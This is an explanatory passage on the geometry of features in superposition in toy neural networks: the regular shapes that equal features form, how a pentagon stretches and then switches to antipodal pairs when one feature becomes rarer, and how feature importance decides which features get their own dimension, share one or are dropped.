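# How unequal importance and frequency change the geometry of features in superposition

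## What regular arrangement do equal features form?

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers at every layer, which we can treat as a vector in a space with one dimension per neuron. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents there, such as a dog's ear in a picture or a French word in a sentence. Much of interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained networks compute, starts from the hypothesis that each feature has its own direction in this space, and that the network records the feature by moving the vector along that direction. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. A network can represent more than m features if it lets their directions overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. But when one feature is active, a readout along the direction of an overlapping feature picks up a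 false signal, or *interference*.

Nobody has a complete list of a real network's features, so most of what is known about the geometry of superposition comes from very small networks and artificial data, where the experimenter chooses the features. The standard example is *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which found that when all features are alike, training places the feature directions at the corners of regular shapes: triangles, pentagons, tetrahedra and a few others.

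### The toy model

The input is a vector x of n numbers, and each number x_i is one feature. With probability S, the *sparsity*, x_i is zero. Otherwise it takes a random value, uniform between 0 and 1. The *density* p = 1 − S is the probability that the feature is active. The network compresses the n numbers into m, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild all n of them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

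W is a matrix with m rows and n columns. Its i-th column, W_i, is the *feature direction* of feature i, the vector that the network multiplies by x_i and adds to h. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Training adjusts both W and the bias b, which has one number per feature.

The second step reuses W, transposed, instead of a separate matrix. The plain-language explainer *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* notes that Wᵀ would undo W exactly if the columns of W were perpendicular and of length one, so it is a sensible choice when the columns come close to that. The reuse also makes the trained network easy to inspect, because everything it does, apart from the bias, is in the n-by-n table WᵀW. The diagonal entries, ‖W_i‖², show how strongly the network represents each feature, and the other entries, W_i·W_j, show how much each pair overlaps. A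 *dropped feature* is one whose column has a length near zero. Rotating all the columns together leaves the table unchanged, so only the shape they form matters.

Training lowers the squared error of the reconstruction, with a weight on each feature:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The weight I_i is the *importance* of feature i. Importance and density are separate settings, so a rare feature can have high importance and a common one almost none.

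### Why some overlap costs nothing

The expected loss is a sum over how many features are active at once. When features are sparse, two cases dominate: inputs with nothing active and inputs with a single active feature. The empty inputs only penalise positive biases. For an input where feature i alone is active, at its full value of 1, Elhage and colleagues split the loss in two. Summed over all the features that could be the active one, the parts are:

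- feature benefit: Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))²
- interference: Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_i·W_j + b_j)²

The benefit part shrinks to zero as the network represents each feature at full strength. The interference part is the false signal that an active feature i produces in the readout of feature j, weighted by the importance of j because j suffers the error.

Without the ReLU, the interference term would be I_j (W_i·W_j)², which is positive whether the overlap is positive or negative. A linear network therefore never gains by representing more features than its m dimensions, so it keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. The ReLU changes this because a negative overlap produces a negative readout for an inactive feature, and the ReLU sets that readout to zero, which is the correct value. Negative overlap therefore adds no error when only one feature is active.

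The smallest case is two features stored in opposite directions in one dimension, with W = [1, −1]. This is called an *antipodal pair*, or digon. The output is exact when only one feature is active. For example, x = (0.7, 0) gives h = 0.7 and an output of (0.7, 0), while x = (0, 0.4) gives h = −0.4 and an output of (0, 0.4). The code fails when both features are active, so x = (0.7, 0.4) gives h = 0.3 and an output of (0.3, 0).

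Whether the antipodal pair is worth having depends on how often both features fire at once. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work out the case of features that are 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Keeping one feature and always reading the other as zero gives an average error of p. The antipodal pair gives 2p², since both readouts are wrong whenever both features fire. The pair therefore has the lower error when p is below 1/2, and at p = 0.05 its error is ten times smaller (0.005 against 0.05). This comparison favors the pair a little, because a network can also set the bias so that a dropped feature reads as its average value. The error from dropping it then falls to p(1 − p), and the pair is better only when p is below 1/3. In both cases, the better arrangement switches abruptly where the two loss curves cross. Elhage and colleagues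 call such a switch a *phase change*, a term borrowed loosely from physics.

The nonlinearity is needed to recover both features of an antipodal pair accurately. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however sparse the features are.

When three features in a plane are 120 degrees apart, every pair has an overlap of −1/2, so the ReLU again removes all interference from a single active feature. But the three directions sum to zero, so an input with all three equally active is indistinguishable from an empty one. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with colours. If red, green and blue are the three directions, a dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) maps to the same point as a salmon with values (1, 2/3, 2/3), because the two differ by equal amounts of all three. The ambiguity disappears if each colour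 contains at most two of the three primaries.

Mapping three dimensions to two loses one direction of the input space. For the triangle, that direction is (1, 1, 1), the pattern with all three features active at once, which is the least likely pattern when features are sparse. The antipodal pair loses (1, 1), and the tetrahedron, which puts four features in three dimensions, loses (1, 1, 1, 1). Elhage and colleagues describe this all-ones direction as the best possible one to lose when features are equally important and equally sparse.

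In m dimensions, however, at most 2m vectors can fit without any two having a positive overlap, and the only arrangement that reaches this number is m antipodal pairs at right angles to each other. Beyond two features per dimension, some features must overlap positively. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, each feature has an overlap of about 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the two features across from it. The network can suppress the positive part with a negative bias and lengthen the vectors to compensate, but it then underestimates weaker features. To silence the neighbours completely when a feature is at full value, the bias would have to be about −0.45, and a feature at half strength would then be reconstructed as 0.28 instead of 0.5. The trained pentagons have only a slight negative bias.

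If there is no bias and the number of represented features is fixed, with all of them having length one and equal importance, the benefit part of the loss is constant. Minimizing the loss then means spreading points over a sphere so that they interfere with each other as little as possible. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem, the problem of how electrons confined to a sphere arrange themselves when they repel one another. Several of its solutions are *uniform polytopes*, shapes in which every corner has the same surroundings. This gives some reason to expect equal features to form regular shapes.

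### How much of a dimension each feature gets

To identify the shapes in a space that nobody can draw, Elhage and colleagues defined the *dimensionality* of a feature, which other work calls its capacity:

D_i = ‖W_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

The sum runs over all features, including i. If no other feature overlaps with feature i, the only nonzero term is ‖W_i‖⁴, so D_i = 1, meaning the feature has a dimension to itself. Overlap of either sign increases the sum and lowers D_i. Dropped features have D_i = 0.

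With vectors of length one, a feature in an antipodal pair has an overlap of 1 with itself and −1 with its opposite, so D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. In a pentagon, the squared overlaps are 1, 0.095 twice and 0.655 twice, which add up to 2.5, so D = 1/2.5 = 2/5.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps with the other features | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | all −1/3 | 3/4 |
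| Triangle | 3 | 2 | all −1/2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | two of 0.31, two of −0.81 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 | some positive, some negative | 3/8 |

In each row, D_i is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features, so the features share the space equally and their dimensionalities add up to the number of dimensions. According to Shi and colleagues, Scherlis and colleagues proved in 2022 that this total can never be higher. When it reaches that limit, the feature directions fall into blocks at right angles to each other. The directions in each block form a *tight frame*, a set of vectors whose squared projections onto any direction in the block add up to the same total. The triangle and the pentagon are tight frames in the plane. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) uses a condition on the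 eigenvalues of the weights to derive a similar result, in which features split into separate clusters that each form a tight frame in their own subspace.

D_i measures geometry only. It does not show how accurately the network rebuilds the feature, which also depends on the density and the bias.

### Four hundred equal features in thirty dimensions

In the main experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained models with n = 400 features and m = 30 dimensions over a range of feature densities. The features in each model were independent, with the same density and an importance of 1. They first computed a crude average, m divided by the sum of all the squared lengths ‖W_i‖². A represented feature has a squared length near 1 and a dropped one near 0, so this average is roughly the number of dimensions per represented feature.

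The average number of dimensions per feature falls as features become sparser and the network packs more of them in, but it levels off at 1 and at 1/2. At 1/2, the features form antipodal pairs, and they stay that way over a wide range of densities. Much of the reason is probably that antipodal pairs hold the most features a space can take before a single active feature starts to disturb others.

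The dimensionalities of individual features cluster at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, the values in the table, with dropped features at 0. As long as features far outnumbered dimensions, adding more features changed little, and doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features represented.

Flat and three-dimensional shapes appear in a space of 30 dimensions because the network divides the space into small subspaces at right angles to each other and puts a small shape in each. The clearest evidence comes from a non-uniform solid, the triangular bipyramid, which solves the Thomson problem for five points on an ordinary sphere. It has a triangle around the equator and one point at each pole. If its five features shared three dimensions evenly, each would have D = 3/5. Elhage and colleagues saw no cluster at that value. They saw clusters at 2/3 and 1/2, which are the values for a triangle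 in a plane and an antipodal pair along the perpendicular line (three times 2/3 plus two times 1/2 makes 3). The pentagonal bipyramid likewise separates into a pentagon and a pair.

Features in perpendicular subspaces cannot interfere with each other, and analyzing one active feature at a time may understate how much this matters. With 400 features at a density of 0.05, about 20 are active on a typical input. A feature in a triangle is exposed to interference from only two others, and usually neither is active. Small, separate shapes therefore limit how many features can interfere with one readout at the same time.

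### How far to trust the shapes

The basic result is solid. Researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, replicated the equal-feature plot, and two members of OpenAI's alignment team reproduced similar dimensionality plots "with very little fuss". *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) adds some mathematical support. It shows that regular polygons are critical points of the loss in a two-dimensional version of the model, meaning that small changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged to first order. But a critical point need not be the best solution. The paper identifies an eight-sided polygon as a critical point, while Elhage and colleagues note that their models do not arrange even six independent features as a hexagon.

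The particular shapes are more sensitive to the details of the model and its training. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, two of the original researchers, later reported that the structure is often cleaner when more features share the available dimensions and when training runs longer, but they looked into this only briefly. The loss function also matters. Shi and colleagues describe a related model by Scherlis and colleagues that uses a quadratic objective. Its optimum tends to be one large block of overlapping features, whereas the ReLU model forms many small polytopes. If changing a toy model's objective is enough to remove the pentagons, they are unlikely to appear intact in a language model.

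Elhage and colleagues wrote that the geometry seems in some ways "too elegant to be true" and saw a good chance that it is at least partly specific to their toy model. They expected superposition itself to carry over to real networks, but called the geometric results "much more uncertain".

All 400 features in the experiment had the same importance and density, so swapping any two would not change the problem, and there was no reason to give one more room than another. The equal shares in the table depend on this symmetry and may not hold when features differ. Elhage and colleagues thought it almost certain that features in real networks are not uniform in this way, and said they were far from a comprehensive theory of the geometry that results when importance and frequency vary.

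## What happens to a pentagon when one feature becomes rarer or more common?

The simplest way to break the symmetry between equal features is to change only one of them. Elhage and colleagues did this with five features in two dimensions. All five had an importance of 1. Four had a density of 0.05, and the density of the fifth varied from model to model. When the fifth also has a density of 0.05, the features form a regular pentagon. About 77% of inputs then have no active features, 20% have one, and a little over 2% have two or more.

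If the fifth feature becomes more common, the other four vectors move away from it, and it gets more of the plane. If it becomes rarer, they move closer to it. The pentagon stretches but keeps its five corners until the fifth feature is about 2.5 times rarer than the others (a density of roughly 0.02 against 0.05), when the best arrangement changes abruptly. The vectors of the four common features then form two antipodal pairs pointing to the corners of a square, and the fifth feature's vector shrinks to zero.

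The switch divides the rare feature's dimensionality equally among the other four features, raising each from 2/5 in the pentagon to 1/2.

### Why the angles move smoothly

Neighbouring features i and j in the pentagon interfere with each other. If their vectors and biases are similar, the expected loss from their overlap is proportional to p_i + p_j and falls as the angle between them grows. With five equal features, every gap between neighbours has the same weight, 2p, and the total loss is lowest when each gap is 72 degrees.

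If the fifth feature has density rp instead of p, the two gaps beside it have weight (1 + r)p and the other three keep weight 2p. At r = 1/2 the weights are 1.5p and 2p, so narrowing the two gaps beside the fifth feature and widening the other three lowers the weighted total of false signals. Each further degree lowers the total by less, because false signals grow quickly as two vectors approach each other, and the vectors settle where moving further would no longer lower it. At r = 2 the weights are 3p and 2p, so the two gaps beside the fifth feature widen and the other three narrow. A small change in r moves the vectors only slightly.

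A more formal argument also suggests that the pentagon moves smoothly. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* shows that the regular pentagon is a non-degenerate critical point for five equal features, meaning that, apart from rotating the whole figure, there is no direction in which the loss stays flat to second order. By the implicit function theorem, a small smooth change in the loss moves such a point a little but does not remove it. The pentagon does have to move, though. *Spectral Superposition* derives conditions under which regular arrangements stay fixed during training, but it assumes that all features are equally sparse.

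The weights also show why the rare feature isn't simply squeezed out gradually. As r approaches zero, the weight of the two gaps beside it falls to p, half the weight of the others. However rarely the feature occurs, its common neighbours keep producing false signals in its readout. The loss from this interference therefore stays above a minimum, while the benefit of representing the feature shrinks in proportion to r, so at some point the loss must exceed the benefit.

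### Why the choice of shape jumps

The losses of the pentagon and the two antipodal pairs both change smoothly as the fifth feature becomes rarer. The pentagon's loss changes slowly because most of it comes from the four common features. The loss of the two pairs falls steeply because almost all of it comes from failing to reconstruct the fifth feature, and that failure matters less the rarer the feature is. The best arrangement switches where the two loss curves cross, as it does in the choice between one antipodal pair and a dropped feature.

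Elhage and colleagues saw this crossing when they plotted the losses of all their trained models, including those that had ended in the worse shape. The points fell along two curves, one for each geometry. The switch is therefore what physicists call a first-order phase change. The lowest achievable loss doesn't jump at the threshold, but its slope changes suddenly, and the weights that achieve it are completely different on the two sides.

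The pentagon keeps stretching smoothly past the threshold, even though it is no longer the best option there. Someone who watched only the angles would therefore see a slightly distorted pentagon just before the threshold and have no reason to expect a switch to a square.

### Working out the threshold

We can estimate where the curves cross by considering only inputs with one active feature. We start with a regular pentagon in which a feature at full value produces zero output for its neighbours (b = −0.309‖W‖², since cos 72° = 0.309) and is itself reconstructed correctly (‖W‖² + b = 1). These two conditions give ‖W‖² = 1.447 and b = −0.447.

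A feature with value x is then reconstructed as zero if x is below 0.309, and as 1.447x − 0.447 otherwise. Since x is uniform between 0 and 1, the average squared error is

∫₀^0.309 x² dx + ∫_0.309^1 0.2(1 − x)² dx ≈ 0.010 + 0.022 = 0.032.

With two antipodal pairs, the only error comes from the dropped feature. When that feature is active, the error averages 1/3, the mean of x².

If we count the activations of each common feature as 1 and those of the fifth as r, the losses are:

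- pentagon: (4 + r) × 0.032
- two antipodal pairs: r/3

When all five features are equal, these come to 0.16 for the pentagon and 0.33 for the pairs, so the pentagon is clearly better. At r = 0.2 they are 0.13 and 0.07, so the pairs are better. The two are equal at r ≈ 0.42, when the fifth feature is about 2.4 times rarer than the others.

This is very close to the reported 2.5, but partly by luck. The calculation uses a cruder bias than a trained network would find, and it ignores inputs with several active features. Correcting these two simplifications moves the threshold in opposite directions.

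The bias matters because fully cancelling the false signal in neighbouring features distorts the active feature more than necessary. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions* derives an exact formula for the loss when exactly one feature is active on every input. The best regular pentagon has vectors of length 1.17 and a bias of −0.28, compared with the −0.447 needed for full cancellation. A feature at full value then produces a false signal of about 0.14 in each neighbour, but weaker features are reconstructed with less distortion. The average loss per active feature falls from 0.032 to 0.0158. Putting 0.0158 into the same equation gives a threshold of r ≈ 0.20, so the fifth feature would have to be five times rarer before the pentagon stopped being the better arrangement.

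Inputs with two active features move the threshold back, because the pentagon reconstructs them poorly. In the square, two active features interfere only if they form an antipodal pair, as in two of the six possible pairs of common features. Those two pairs each have an average loss of 1/3, and the other four have none. In the pentagon, every pair interferes. With the same length and bias as before, the average loss is about 0.08 for two active neighbours and about 0.41 for two active features that are not neighbours. Part of the larger loss comes from the inactive feature between them, which receives a false signal from both.

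At the baseline density with five equal features, inputs with two active features are nearly ten times rarer than inputs with one. They still contribute more to the pentagon's total loss, because the pentagon's errors are very small when only one feature is active. If we include all combinations of active features, the threshold for a regular pentagon is r ≈ 0.34, where the feature is about three times rarer.

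| Basis for the threshold | How much rarer the fifth feature must be |
|---|---|
| Bias silences neighbours completely; one active feature at a time | 2.4 times |
| Best bias for a regular pentagon; one active feature at a time | 5 times |
| The same pentagon; all combinations at a baseline density of 0.05 | About 3 times |
| Trained models of Elhage and colleagues | About 2.5 times |

The third estimate still assumes the pentagon stays regular. Letting it stretch, or adjusting its lengths and biases to the actual mix of inputs, can only lower its loss, so the pentagon should persist until the fifth feature is somewhat rarer still. This moves the estimate slightly further from the reported threshold. The reported figure is approximate, though, and I wouldn't read much into the difference between 2.5 and 3. The calculation explains why there is a threshold and why it lies at a small multiple,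 but it doesn't determine the exact value.

It also suggests that 2.5 is not a universal ratio. If all the features were much sparser, inputs with two active features would hardly matter and the threshold would move towards five. The threshold also depends on the distribution of feature values. If every active feature had a value of exactly 1, the first pentagon in the calculation would reconstruct it perfectly and output zero for all the others. With one active feature at a time, the pentagon would then have no loss, and dropping the fifth feature would not help, however rare it was. Any threshold would have to come from inputs with several active features.

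We can make the same comparison when the fifth feature is more common than the rest. The best feature to drop would then be one of the four ordinary ones, for a loss of 1/3. In the first version of the calculation, this equals the pentagon's loss when (4 + r) × 0.032 = 1/3, or r ≈ 6.5. But the fifth feature would then be active on about a third of all inputs, so it would often coincide with another feature and the calculation would no longer be reliable. Elhage and colleagues describe only a stretching of the pentagon when one feature is more common.

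### Why training often stops in the worse shape

The threshold marks where the best arrangement changes, but a single training run may not find it. Elhage and colleagues report that gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, has trouble moving from one geometry to the other. To get clean results, they trained each model several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. They found it much harder to optimize in two dimensions than even in three.

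A short calculation shows where the trouble comes from. Suppose a network already has the two antipodal pairs, and the vector of the fifth feature grows from zero to a small length ε. It now points somewhere between two of the common features, or directly along one of them. With one active feature at a time, and counting activations as before, three parts of the loss change:

- The error on the fifth feature falls by about 2rε²/3.
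- False signals from the fifth feature add rε²/3 to the errors on the common features.
- False signals from the common features add ε²/3 to the error on the fifth.

The net change in loss is (1 − r)ε²/3, which is an increase whenever the fifth feature is rarer than the others. Slightly negative biases on the common features would reduce this increase, but not enough to lower the loss if r is below roughly 0.6. Gradient descent therefore doesn't start growing the fifth vector, even at values of r where a complete pentagon would have a lower loss. Adding the vector lowers the loss only once it is long and the other four have moved to make room for it.

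A network that starts with a pentagon can also keep it after the fifth feature has become too rare for a pentagon to be the best arrangement overall, because the stretched pentagon is still better than any arrangement close to it. Near the threshold, a run's final shape therefore depends on where it started as well as on the density of the fifth feature.

A strongly negative bias makes a dropped feature even harder to recover. If the feature's vector is short and its bias is well below zero, its ReLU outputs zero on every input, which researchers call a dead neuron. Small changes to the bias then have no effect on the loss, and slightly lengthening the vector doesn't improve the feature's reconstruction.

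### Competing shapes among equal features

Later studies of these shapes have mostly used equal features, but they show more clearly how training gets stuck. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions* examined six equal features in two dimensions, again with exactly one active at a time. In one set of experiments, training started from a square with a little random noise. The loss often plateaued for a long time, then dropped suddenly as the arrangement of the vectors changed. The plateaus matched the losses of known critical points, including squares with one or more unused features and pentagons with one. Of 30 runs, only about a quarter moved from one recognized arrangement to another, and several of those went from a square to a pentagon.

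None of the runs went from a pentagon to a hexagon, although the hexagon has a lower loss under these conditions (0.048 against 0.069). The paper suggests that the move may be possible but very unlikely at any given step. Elhage and colleagues also observed that their models do not arrange six independent features as a hexagon. This may be because training fails to reach the hexagon, even though it may be the better shape at sufficiently low densities.

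The same paper compares the shapes in a second way, which avoids the problem of getting stuck. Instead of following one training run, it samples from the Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over all possible weights given a set of training examples. For n examples, each shape has an approximate score of

n × loss + λ log n + a constant,

and the shape with the lowest score has the most probability. The number λ measures the complexity of the shape. It is 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon, which has to fix one more vector and one more bias. With few examples, the simpler pentagon wins despite its higher loss. As n grows, the loss term becomes more important and the hexagon takes over. The formula predicts a switch at about 600 examples, and the sampling found it between 600 and 700.

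Two curves cross here too, but as the number of examples changes rather than the density. With five features, the posterior moves from the square to the pentagon as the number of examples grows. If this carries over to unequal features, the amount of data should also affect the threshold. A rare feature appears in fewer examples, so a small dataset gives less reason to prefer the more complex arrangement that includes it. The paper didn't test this, and it warns that the Bayesian switches need not coincide with the sudden changes during training.

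Neubauer and Assis reproduced these results in a small, informal project and extended them to denser inputs. They also used six equal features in two dimensions, but each input value was either zero or one, and at least one feature was always active. They did 4,000 runs in total, with 200 random seeds at each of ten sparsity levels for each of two kinds of starting point: a noisy square, and the hexagon that is best when features are very sparse.

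The shape with the lowest loss depended on the sparsity. It was a hexagon at sparsities of 0.964 and above, a pentagon with a single axis of symmetry at 0.938, and one of several squares at 0.811. Training that started from a noisy square seldom reached the hexagon, even where the hexagon was best, though Neubauer and Assis add that it would have done so more often with a larger step size. Dead neurons seemed to be the main reason these runs had higher losses on average. The squares also persisted. One run at a sparsity of 0.993 was still a square after 20,000 passes through the data, and it had the highest loss of any run at that level.

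In the one-feature experiment, pentagons and squares both appeared among the good solutions at a sparsity of 0.892. Losses varied more within each shape than between the two. We should expect this near a crossing, the sparsity at which both shapes have equal loss. The two shapes differ greatly in geometry but perform almost equally well, so small accidents of training can decide which one the network learns. Such near-ties matter more when there are many features and many possible arrangements.

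Neither study varied the density of one feature alone, so they support the explanation for the switch but don't test where it happens. *Spectral Superposition* includes some plots for features of mixed sparsity, but its models have 1,024 features in 256 dimensions, where nobody can follow a single pentagon as it stretches and breaks. The figure of 2.5 still comes only from the original experiment, which used one baseline density and one distribution of feature values.

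## Which features get a dimension of their own, which share one, and which are dropped?

Even a common feature can be dropped from the hidden layer if errors on it add little to the loss. When all features are equally common and differ only in importance, the network tends to give the most important ones a dimension each, make the next ones share dimensions, and drop the rest. How important a feature must be to get its own dimension depends on how sparse the features are.

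### Sharing starts among the less important features

The smallest demonstration by Elhage and colleagues uses five features of different importance in two dimensions. With no sparsity, the network places the two most important features at right angles and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores the four most important features as two antipodal pairs and drops the fifth. At 90% sparsity, it stores all five as a pentagon.

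A second experiment has 20 features in 5 dimensions. The importance of feature i is 0.7^i, so each feature matters 30% less than the one before, and the first matters almost 900 times as much as the last. On dense inputs, the ReLU model behaves like a linear one. It gives each of the five most important features its own dimension and sets the bias of every other feature to that feature's average value. As the inputs become sparser, the model also represents less important features. These start sharing dimensions first, in antipodal pairs, while the most important features keep their own. At high sparsity, every represented feature shares dimensions with others, some overlaps become positive, and the biases turn negative. Readers can retrain this model at densities from 1 down to 0.001 on the interactive page *Toy Model of Superposition*.

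Elhage and colleagues found essentially the same pattern in a larger model, with 80 features in 20 dimensions and an importance of 0.9^i. We should expect this because both models have four features per dimension and similar importance curves. Halfway down the list of features, importance has fallen to about 3% of its starting value in the small model and 1.5% in the large one.

### Two features in one dimension

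In these experiments, the representations of many features change at once, which makes it hard to see what determines how any one of them is represented. Elhage and colleagues therefore reduced the problem to two features and one dimension. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1, varied the importance of the second, "extra" feature from 0.1 to 10, and varied the density of both features together from 1 to 0.01. At each combination they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the rest. Their map of the results, which they call a phase diagram, has three regions, in which the extra feature is dropped, shares the dimension in an antipodal pair, or has the dimension to itself.

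They compared this map with a theoretical one, which shows which of three fixed arrangements, W = [1, 0], W = [0, 1] or W = [1, −1], has the lowest loss at each point. The two maps broadly agree, and in both the best arrangement changes abruptly.

To find the boundary between dropping and sharing, let the extra feature have importance I, no greater than 1, and let both features have density p.

An antipodal pair without biases makes errors only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². Each output is then too low by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so the pair costs

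p²(1 + I)/6.

If the network instead drops the extra feature and always outputs its average value, p/2, the squared error equals the variance of the feature. The cost is

I(p/3 − p²/4).

Sharing has the lower cost when

p < 4I / (2 + 5I).

| Importance of the extra feature | Sharing is better below a density of |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |

For an unimportant feature, the threshold is close to 2I. Sharing a dimension reduces the loss on the unimportant feature by an amount proportional to I each time that feature appears, but it increases the loss on the important feature each time the two appear together. Because the reduction is small, it outweighs the increase only if the two features rarely appear together.

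If the extra feature is the more important of the two, the same calculation applies with the roles reversed, so at an importance of 10 the threshold is again 0.16. Above a density of 0.57, sharing is never the best option, so the extra feature goes directly from being dropped to taking the whole dimension as its importance passes 1.

### An exact solution with smoother transitions

The theoretical map is based on only three sets of weights, but training can produce others. Tom McGrath, a research scientist at DeepMind, solved the two-feature case exactly for a model without biases, in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper. His solution gives the loss for every pair of weights, so he could look for the minima directly.

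Some of the transitions between dropping a feature, having it share a dimension and giving it its own are smooth. The best weights often resemble an antipodal pair but differ from [1, −1], and they change gradually with density. This explains why the trained phase diagram looks blurred near the point where the three regions meet. For an extra feature with an importance of 0.1, if the first feature's vector has length 1 and there are no biases, the best length for the extra feature's vector is about 0.97 at a density of 0.05 and about 0.86 at 0.15. The shorter vector interferes less with the more important feature.

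McGrath also found a solution in which both features point the same way with weights near 1/√2, so the model outputs the average of their two values for each feature. He called this the "confused feature" regime, and it occurs when both features are important and common. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realised this could happen without correlated features.

McGrath's version has no bias, which seems to matter here. When two features are equally important, pointing them the same way and outputting their average gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, the same as dropping one feature and using a bias to output its mean. Without a bias, dropping a feature gives a loss of p/3, so pointing both features the same way is better. In a model with biases, the two options are equally good when the importances are equal, and dropping the less important feature is better when they differ. The third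 solution is real, but it probably matters less in the full model than in McGrath's version.

His loss surfaces also support the idea that networks get stuck. Some settings have two separate minima, and near a transition the better one can attract far fewer starting points than the worse one. The switch between the antipodal and the confused solution appears abrupt.

### Three features in two dimensions

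With a second dimension, an important feature can have its own dimension while other features share. Elhage and colleagues repeated the experiment with two features of importance 1 and an extra feature of importance I. Their theoretical map compares four arrangements. Under the same assumptions as before, the costs are:

| Arrangement | Cost |
|---|---|
| Drop the extra feature | I(p/3 − p²/4) |
| Drop one of the other two | p/3 − p²/4 |
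| Pair the extra feature with one of the others | p²(1 + I)/6 |
| Pair the other two and give the extra feature its own dimension | p²/3 |

The boundary for dropping the extra feature is the same as with one dimension. When the features are sparse enough for some of them to share, the extra feature shares a dimension if its importance is below 1 and gets its own if its importance is above 1. This second boundary doesn't depend on the density. The network has to pair two of the three features, and pairing them adds p²/6 times the sum of their importances to the loss, so the loss is always lowest when the two least important features are paired.

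The theoretical map leaves out a fifth arrangement, the triangle. This makes little difference when features are equally important. For sparse features, a regular triangle of unit vectors without biases has a loss of about 0.375p², slightly more than the 0.333p² for a pair plus a dedicated dimension.

### From three features to a ranked list

The same losses predict the order in which features start to share dimensions in the model with 20 features in 5 dimensions. Suppose each dimension can hold either one feature or an antipodal pair. To add a sixth feature, the network must make one of the top five share its dimension, and choosing the fifth adds the least loss. To add the seventh, it makes the fourth share, and so on up the list.

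| Feature added | Feature that loses its own dimension | Ratio of their importances | Happens below a density of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | 5th | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 7th | 4th | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 8th | 3rd | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 9th | 2nd | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 10th | 1st | 0.04 | 0.07 |

At a density of 0.3, for example, features 1 to 3 have a dimension each, features 4 to 7 share two dimensions, and the network drops the other thirteen. At 0.1, only feature 1, the most important, still has its own. This matches the order that Elhage and colleagues observed. The most important feature is the last to share because the features left to add by then are much less important, so sharing is worthwhile only if it is very rarely active at the same time as the feature it shares with.

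The calculation doesn't determine which features end up opposite each other, because with equal densities every way of pairing the same set of features gives the same total loss. It also stops at ten features, the most that five dimensions can hold without positive overlaps. Beyond ten, the thresholds depend on the biases.

### Capacity as a limited budget

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats the same choice as a problem of dividing limited capacity among features. A feature's capacity is its dimensionality, and the capacities of all the features cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. Training should therefore allocate capacity where it lowers the loss most.

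At the best allocation, all features that get part of a dimension have the same marginal return, meaning the same fall in loss per unit of added capacity. If one had a higher return than another, moving a little capacity to it from the other would lower the loss. A feature that already has a whole dimension can have a higher return, because its capacity can't exceed one dimension, and a dropped feature can have a lower return, because it has no capacity to take away.

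Whether features share a dimension depends on how the return changes as a feature gets more capacity. If returns diminish, the first half of a dimension is worth more to a feature than the second half, so it makes sense to divide the dimension between two similar features. If returns increase, the network does better by representing one feature fully and dropping the other, so every feature gets either a whole dimension or none. In the models that Scherlis and colleagues studied, sparse features have diminishing returns and dense features have increasing returns.

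This argument requires only that extra capacity never increases the loss and that the network can divide the budget in any way. It is therefore more general than the comparison of fixed arrangements, but it gives no numbers without a specific loss.

### The quadratic model

To get numbers, Scherlis and colleagues built a model that they could solve exactly. It has to compute a single output, the weighted sum of squares Σ v_i x_i², where v_i sets how much feature i matters. It has fewer neurons than features, and each neuron squares a weighted sum of the inputs. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. With the best bias, the expected loss is

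(k − 1) Σ_i (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)².

The first part measures how badly the model represents each feature, and the second measures interference. The kurtosis k is the average of x_i⁴, which is high when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large. For a feature that is uniform between −a and a when active, k = 1.8/p. Sparser features have a higher kurtosis, which makes representing them matter more relative to interference.

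When k is above 3, the best capacity for feature i is

D_i = ((k − 1)v_i/λ − 2) / (k − 3),

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 cut to 1. The constant λ is the same for all features, and its value makes the capacities add up to m. A feature gets a dimension to itself when v_i is above λ, and none when v_i is below 2λ/(k − 1). In between, its share rises in a straight line with v_i.

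For example, take six features and three neurons at a density of 0.1, so k = 18. Five of the features have v = 1. If the sixth also has v = 1, every feature gets half a dimension. The model drops the sixth feature if its v is below 0.18 and gives it a whole dimension if its v is above about 2.1. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the importances I_i of the ReLU model, because in the quadratic model the loss from dropping a feature grows with the square of v_i.

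When k is 3 or less, which for these features means a density of 0.6 or more, features stop sharing dimensions and the m features with the largest v_i each get their own. At exactly k = 3 the returns are constant, so if all the features have the same v, any division that uses the whole budget is equally good.

### Where the ReLU model departs from this account

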